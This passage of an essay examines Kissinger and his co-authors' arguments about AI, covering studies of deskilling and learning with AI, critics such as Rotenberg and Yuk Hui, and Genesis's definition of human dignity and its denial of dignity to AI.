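A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI. It was 36.3 percent afterwards, which was not a significant change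 from the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, from 28.3 percent before AI to 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because a hospital that finds AI useful will probably keep it, and its doctors will need their unaided skill when the system fails.

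Students, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students two versions of GPT-4 for practicing mathematics. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints. Practice grades rose by 48 percent with the plain chatbot and by 127 percent with the tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, the students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI also overestimated how much they were learning, so they might not have noticed the problem.

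Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar effects among adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people, gave some of them GPT-5 and then removed it without warning. In the largest experiment, people who had used AI then solved 71 percent of fraction problems on their own, compared with 77 percent in the control group. In a reading test, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. The AI users also skipped 8 percent of the reading questions, compared with 1 percent in the control group. Kissinger had feared in 2021 that easy answers would make people lose their stubbornness, and this is the closest anyone has come to measuring that loss. The evidence is still slight, because the difference in skipping was not significant in the largest experiment, and the experiments tested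 people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even a day.

In a third experiment, by contrast, access to AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

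Incentives may partly explain why AI helped these students and harmed the others. The undergraduates knew that their performance would affect their pay, whereas Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers. The way people used AI probably mattered too. Most of the undergraduates who used it worked with it, often asking it to explain concepts. In Liu and colleagues' largest experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said that they had mainly used it to get answers, and they did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints. But people in both studies chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

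Evidence from the workplace is just as mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. In another, programmers who learned a new code library with AI help did much worse on a later test without AI. Much of the evidence on critical thinking comes from surveys. In one from 2025, office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI, but making less effort on a task does not necessarily mean losing the ability to do it.

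### Obedience, religion and democracy

Very little evidence supports the last steps of the argument. People in the experiments dealt privately with a chatbot for a few minutes and lost little or nothing by ignoring it, whereas the ideological movements that Kissinger and his co-authors gave as precedents had police and prisons. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in technology were more likely to surrender to the chatbot, but trusting a tool is very different from mystic religiosity, and a person can copy a chatbot's answer out of laziness without revering the chatbot.

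The threat to democracy is more plausible because it does not require the public to believe in the machine. Müller treats Kissinger's point as a fundamental problem for democracies, which would be deferring to a machine that is thought to decide better than people but gives no reasons. If a government used such a system to set policy, ministers could defend a decision only by citing the system's record. The opposition could not attack the reasons because nobody would know them, so voters would still have elections but much less to argue about.

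Müller also describes opaque systems as part of a power structure. Someone who is refused bail or a credit card often cannot find out how the system reached that result, and has to live with it whether or not they trust the system. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, though lawyers dispute how far that right goes. Kissinger and his co-authors also worried that the few people and institutions controlling the best machines would come to lead everyone else.

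### Two critics

Marc Rotenberg accused Kissinger of helping to bring about what he had warned against. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review of *The Age of AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, Rotenberg wrote that the book dropped the warnings of Kissinger's 2018 essay and treated the advance of AI as inevitable. The book uses Kant to show that human knowledge has limits. Rotenberg replied that Kant also told people to have the courage to use their own understanding and warned them against "guardians" who impose their judgment on others. He likened these guardians to an "AI priesthood" that expects people to accept its machines' predictions without question. He contrasted this with Galileo's telescope, which helped people challenge an established authority.

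The appeal to Kant is apt. In that essay, published in 1784, Kant complained of people who let a book, a pastor or a doctor do their thinking for them, and blamed laziness and cowardice. His complaint is close to Kissinger's fear of easy answers, and it suggests that the temptation is much older than AI. Rotenberg is less convincing when he says that Kissinger and his co-authors want people to accept being refused credit without an explanation. His review quotes no passage to support this. It does quote their remark that failing to use a superior AI "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent", but there they were predicting what people will think, without saying that people will be right. In 2023 the same three authors urged people to interrogate AI's answers.

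Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* mocked the 2023 essay, pointing out that the program expected to transform human consciousness could not do elementary arithmetic. This was fair at the time, since the essay described the "seeming perfection" of ChatGPT's answers while also reporting that ChatGPT had invented references. The criticism about arithmetic has aged badly, because AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof three and a half years later. Gizmodo also noted that Schmidt had the most to gain from a panic about AI, an objection that applies however good the models become.

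More capable machines both weaken and strengthen Kissinger's argument. If a system is nearly always right, following it is often sensible. But its users then get little practice at catching errors, and are less likely to notice the rare one that matters.

### What the authors proposed

Kissinger and his co-authors thought people could keep judging for themselves. They wanted people to learn to question AI systems methodically, through "rigorous training and copious practice", and to decide which questions to reserve for human thought. They relied more on strong cultural norms than on law to limit society's dependence on machines. They also wanted teachers to use AI for instruction through argument and questioning.

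Training may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Asking the machine for its reasons does not always help either, because a persuasive explanation can increase trust without making it easier to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

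Kissinger and his co-authors did not say which questions people should keep for themselves. Norms might restrain someone tempted to let a chatbot do all their writing, but they offer little to a person whom an agency has already judged by machine. Changing how students are taught has the best support, since the tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested prevented most of the harm while still helping students practice.

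STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. A machine may therefore have found the result, but a person must be able to explain it, which is roughly what Kissinger meant by understanding. The test is imperfect, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote and nobody can interrupt a video to ask a question. But questioning every author in person would be a large task, since the conference listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous meetings received.

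## What AI means for human dignity and identity

In their 2021 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked what people are if AI "thinks". The question assumes that people have defined themselves by their reason and would lose what sets them apart if something else could reason too. They didn't answer it there, but raised further questions, such as whether an AI that wrote the best screenplay of the year should win the Oscar. Kissinger's other texts do offer answers, and between 2018 and 2024 the answers shifted from what people can do to what people are worth.

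### Thinking, affection and judgment

Kissinger gave his first answer in The Atlantic in 2018, where he wrote that "the games are not only about winning; they are about thinking". A Go player who loses to a program still gains whatever there is to gain from working out the moves. He feared that people who copied the machine or accepted its results would lose a capacity he considered the essence of human cognition. This is a good answer for games, and professionals have gone on playing Go since AlphaGo, but it works poorly for medicine, where a patient wants the right diagnosis and would not accept a worse one so that the doctor could work it out unaided.

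In the 2019 essay in The Atlantic, Kissinger and his two co-authors noted that digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa could seem wise to children and that many lonely old people already treated them as friends. They worried that people would come to feel emotions toward AI that it was "incapable of reciprocating". Owners were already naming their robot vacuum cleaners and seeing intentions in them. The three writers thought that in many parts of the world digital companions might replace parents, friends and teachers as a child's main source of conversation and knowledge.

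In 2021 Kissinger and his co-authors added the case of a nursing-home resident whose AI reminds her to take her medicine, calls paramedics if she falls and keeps her company. They asked whether her family could visit less, and whether it should. The example works whether or not the machine thinks, because her relatives might have neglected her even if she felt less lonely. But Kissinger and his co-authors gave no evidence of how such attachments turn out, and the machine could clearly benefit a resident who never had visitors.

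In 2023, Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher called in The Wall Street Journal for people to "reassert our humanity by ensuring that machines remain objects", and for schools to preserve a vision of humans as "uniquely capable of rendering holistic judgments". But holistic judgment is an ability, and the same essay describes machines moving from pattern recognition toward "multidimensional thinking". If machines get there, holistic judgment will no longer distinguish humans from them. Deciding to treat a machine as an object also doesn't settle what it is.

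*Genesis* avoids part of this problem by basing human worth on dignity, which does not depend on being smarter than a machine. The 2021 essay had already listed "the dignity and moral agency of humans" among the values that should shape AI.

Kissinger's two co-authors finished the book after he died, so it is uncertain how much of any passage is his. In an interview that Losey (2025) describes in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter the week before he died. If so, Kissinger at least saw the discussion of dignity, which is in the last numbered chapter, but Schmidt was promoting the book when he said this.

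### Coevolution

*Genesis* argues that one question should define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" Coevolution, in which people change themselves to keep pace with AI, would make people more like the machines. According to The Washington Times (2024), *Genesis* points out that engineers are already working on closer fusion with machines, for example through brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain's electrical signals directly to a device. It also imagines a society that creates a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI.

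They considered such redesign generally undesirable because it might split humanity into several lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others". People with AI-enhanced minds might also come to depend, biologically and psychologically, on a "foreign" intelligence. Losey also quotes their warning that a biological upgrade could backfire and leave people more limited than before. They therefore preferred to make machines more like people by teaching the machines about human nature.

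These dangers help explain why Kissinger and his coauthors call attempts at "premature coevolution" reckless. People would be altering human beings, perhaps for all later generations, before agreeing on what they wanted to keep. A definition of dignity is supposed to help them agree. The word "premature" allows for coevolution later, but Kissinger and his coauthors don't say what would make it safe.

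### The definition of dignity

In a passage of the book headed *Defining Humanity*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt look for an attribute that most of humanity could support. They want it so that people can recognize when someone is using AI to violate dignity and can tell whether an AI could ever possess it. They also want machines to learn it, because a machine that compares people only by performance might not allow for mercy.

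In their definition, dignity "inheres" in certain creatures, so no government grants it. These creatures are "born vulnerable and mortal" and are therefore insecure and afraid, so they can lose something by choosing. They act "despite their natural inclinations", as a frightened person does when telling the truth anyway. They "can and do" use their freedom, so the ability alone is not enough. They also reject "their conception of evil" and choose "their conception of good".

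The last part sets no outside standard for what is good. A fanatic who overcomes fear to die for a murderous cause, sincerely believing it to be good, meets every condition. According to The Washington Times, the authors did not believe that good and evil were self-evident. This explains the wording but doesn't solve the problem.

A more serious difficulty is whether people already have dignity or must earn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* distinguishes human dignity, an unearned worth that everyone shares equally, from older meanings such as rank and integrity, which people have when they live up to a standard. On the usual reading of Kant, which some scholars dispute, people have inherent worth because they are capable of rational self-government, and nobody may treat them merely as a means. *Genesis* describes Kant's view with apparent approval, but then says that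 those who can achieve dignity should, and that those who do "merit a special level of respect", which is much closer to integrity than to inherent worth.

*Genesis* defines dignity as partly inherent and partly achieved. This undercuts one of the book's reasons for choosing dignity, which is that international political instruments and the world's faiths already include it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirms the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and a dignity that people have to achieve cannot draw on that document's authority. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender's *Neither Beast nor God* (The New Atlantis) is about the same ambiguity, whether dignity is something everyone shares or something that marks out the more admirable.

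The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a possible defense, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Human rights charters describe dignity as inherent but also require people to establish it. Waldron sees no contradiction, because someone can have the status of a free person while living in chains. But the requirement he defends applies to other people, who must recognize the enslaved person's freedom, while *Genesis* places the demand on the person whose dignity is in question.

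Kissinger's own life shows why it matters whether dignity is inherent or achieved. In April 1945, aged 21, he helped liberate the Ahlem concentration camp near Hanover, and he wrote that the prisoners "barely looked human". If dignity is inherent, the camp violated theirs whatever they had done with their freedom before or during their imprisonment, but if dignity is an achievement, someone would first have to ask how each of them had lived.

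The paper acknowledges that its definition might leave out a person who is conscious but unresponsive, and suggests an amendment under which dignity, "once won, does not depart from us". This protects an adult who loses the power to choose after a stroke, but not a newborn baby or someone whose disability has prevented such choices since birth, because neither has won dignity in the first place. One could reply that a baby will choose one day, but that would not help the disabled person, and it would mean giving up the words "and do".

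They called the definition imperfect, which would do little harm in a philosophical discussion, but they wanted machines to learn dignity, either as a rule or through training. A machine that applied this definition literally would have to work out who had earned respect, and it would overlook some of the people who most need protection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other proposed grounds for dignity, each with a drawback. Basing dignity on membership of the human species would include every baby but exclude machines without giving a reason. Basing it on sentience, the capacity to feel, would also include babies, along with many animals and any AI that turned out to feel.

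### Choice and passivity

Because the authors' definition of dignity includes freedom, they thought people might "expect—or even demand" that others keep making conscious choices. They worried that a large share of humanity would become passive consumers of AI-generated content. They were still fairly hopeful, and pointed to the rich and the retired as evidence of how people live without having to work. They thought most people would, given time, find things to do "for pleasure and pride".

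Their chapter on security is hard to reconcile with this demand. It says that only AI can successfully manage some of the risks of AI, and that people may accept a machine as an impartial third party, as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. Handing over a decision can itself be a conscious choice, but it remains one only as long as people can take the decision back. A country would find it much harder to dismiss a system its defense depends on than a couple would to dismiss a mediator.

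### Why the authors deny dignity to AI

Kissinger and his co-authors conclude that an AI could "likely not" have dignity, because AIs are not born and do not die, feel neither insecurity nor fear, and lack the inclinations and individuality that would make a conception of good their own. The last reason is the strongest, since a program that merely carries out someone else's idea of good has not chosen it.

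Birth and death are harder to justify as parts of the definition. On Kant's view, a machine capable of moral reasoning might have dignity, and Kissinger and his coauthors recognize this when they ask whether AIs could come to meet the requirements. Under their definition, however, an AI that really chose its own good would still lack dignity because nobody had given birth to it. There is a stronger case for including fear and mortality, because a being with nothing to lose cannot be brave. Yet the same reasoning would threaten the dignity of a person whom engineers had freed from fear or aging. That is an odd reason to respect someone less, though it may be another argument against coevolution.

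The authors expected that AIs would soon have personalities, express emotions and tell jokes, and proposed treating them "like literary characters". They wrote that Hamlet is only a special combination of words. He cannot feel a prickle in the eye, and he is trapped inside his play, unable to make a new choice. They considered AI, which consists of code and silicon, "much the same".

The comparison with Hamlet is a useful warning against inferring feelings from words. A moving speech by Hamlet is no evidence that Hamlet suffers, and a chatbot that writes sad sentences may feel no sadness. But the comparison fails when applied to choice, because Shakespeare fixed Hamlet's lines four centuries ago, whereas a chatbot composes its reply to whatever the user has just written, and AI agents carry out long tasks in steps that nobody wrote for them. Whether any of this amounts to freedom is a hard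 question, but the authors cannot settle it by pointing out that AI runs on silicon, since someone could just as dismissively describe a person as a collection of cells.

They were also less certain than the comparison suggests. Earlier in the same passage they allowed that an AI might belong to "a separate, similarly dignified category" and deserve its own standard of treatment. In 2023 Kissinger had wanted machines to remain objects, but this passage at least leaves open the possibility that they might not.

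### The authors' own objections, and the reviewers'

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expected critics to object that their definition of dignity was minimal and vague enough to please everyone, and that it missed the idea that humans are worth preserving for their own sake. They also quoted the 19th-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who called dignity "the shibboleth of all perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Schopenhauer thought moralists used the impressive word to hide their lack of any real basis for morality.

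The authors replied that their version of dignity draws attention to human fragility as well as freedom, and urges people toward good they have not yet achieved. Such an appeal can inspire people, but it doesn't answer Schopenhauer, who wanted to know what the word "dignity" was based on. The authors did concede that dignity alone "cannot be enough" and left it to others to add further attributes.

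Reviewers of *Genesis* mostly valued parts of the book other than its definition of dignity. Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, praised its "holistic analysis" of what a superior intelligence would mean for humanity, but thought it most interesting on how hostile states might cooperate. Coleman, in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, singled out its treatment of powerful technology companies and did not discuss the definition of dignity. Losey, who studied philosophy in Vienna, was the most sympathetic to its Kantian ideas and recommended the book, but said the philosophical parts took concentration.

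Others complained of vagueness. Publishers Weekly called the advice to develop AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions" a "vague cop-out". That is a little harsh, because the book's definition of dignity is an attempt to state those convictions, but the definition does not get very far because it leaves each chooser to decide what "good" means. The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) found the book frustrating and thought the passage on literary characters was confused about both morality and the direction of AI. The New York Journal of Books credited the book with asking the big questions, but thought that deference to Kissinger's legacy sometimes made it less critical.

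### Yuk Hui's reply

The philosopher Yuk Hui had already challenged the search for one account of humanity. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) responded to Kissinger's first essay by asking why more capable machines should end the Enlightenment. Kissinger had treated the Enlightenment as a body of philosophical ideas that technology spread. Hui argued that technology itself embodies a form of reason and now carries on the Enlightenment's work of making the world uniform. He therefore called the rapid advance of AI "not a rupture, but the continuation of the Enlightenment".

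Hui also thought Kissinger had left out the politics. European powers used ships and weapons to colonize the world, and the spread of their technology drew other societies into a single history led by Europe, but later exposed the West to competition. Oswald Spengler, one of the subjects of Kissinger's undergraduate thesis, complained in 1931 that the "white" peoples had given away their technical knowledge, and cited Japan's performance in its war against Russia in 1904–5. Hui saw China's rise as a present-day example of such competition. On this reading, the end of reason that Kissinger perceived was partly the West's loss of its central position.

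Hui saw a universal idea of humanity as part of the problem because it lets one civilization present its own path as everyone's. Hui quoted the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who called the concept of humanity a useful instrument of imperialist expansion, and Hui proposed suspending the inherited concept. Hui wanted societies to redirect AI rather than abandon it, drawing on many "cosmotechnics", the different ways in which cultures connect technology with their understanding of the cosmos. Hui pointed out that acceleration in physics can mean a change of direction as well as speed, and that technology could accelerate in that sense too.

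Kissinger's side has a good answer to the first argument. He used "the Enlightenment" to mean people testing claims with their own reason, and that practice could decline even as machines spread the Enlightenment's technology around the world. Hui's claim that reason lives on in technology does little to address this concern if hardly anyone can follow the reasoning.

Their answer on culture is weaker. Kissinger and his co-authors did recognize cultural differences, and suggested in 2019 that AI companions might spread further in Japan than in the West, partly because Shinto holds that objects can have spirits. *Genesis* says that no single culture should expect to dictate the morality of the machines another relies on, so machines would have to learn different rules in each country. But this gives each country different rules for the same kind of machine, whereas Hui wanted different ideas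 of what technology is for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews historical evidence that supports both sides on the question of humanity itself. The historian Samuel Moyn traces the modern constitutional idea of dignity to a specifically Christian conception of democracy, the kind of hidden origin Hui suspected, but the political scientist Jack Donnelly found ideas of human dignity in cultures to which the idea of rights was foreign. Kissinger, whose family fled Nazi Germany in 1938, also had reason to fear what happens when a state stops recognizing a common humanity. Hui could build on his earlier book about Chinese ideas of technology, but Hui's essay describes no AI system based on those ideas and offers no standard by which an outsider could object if such a system degraded the people living under it.
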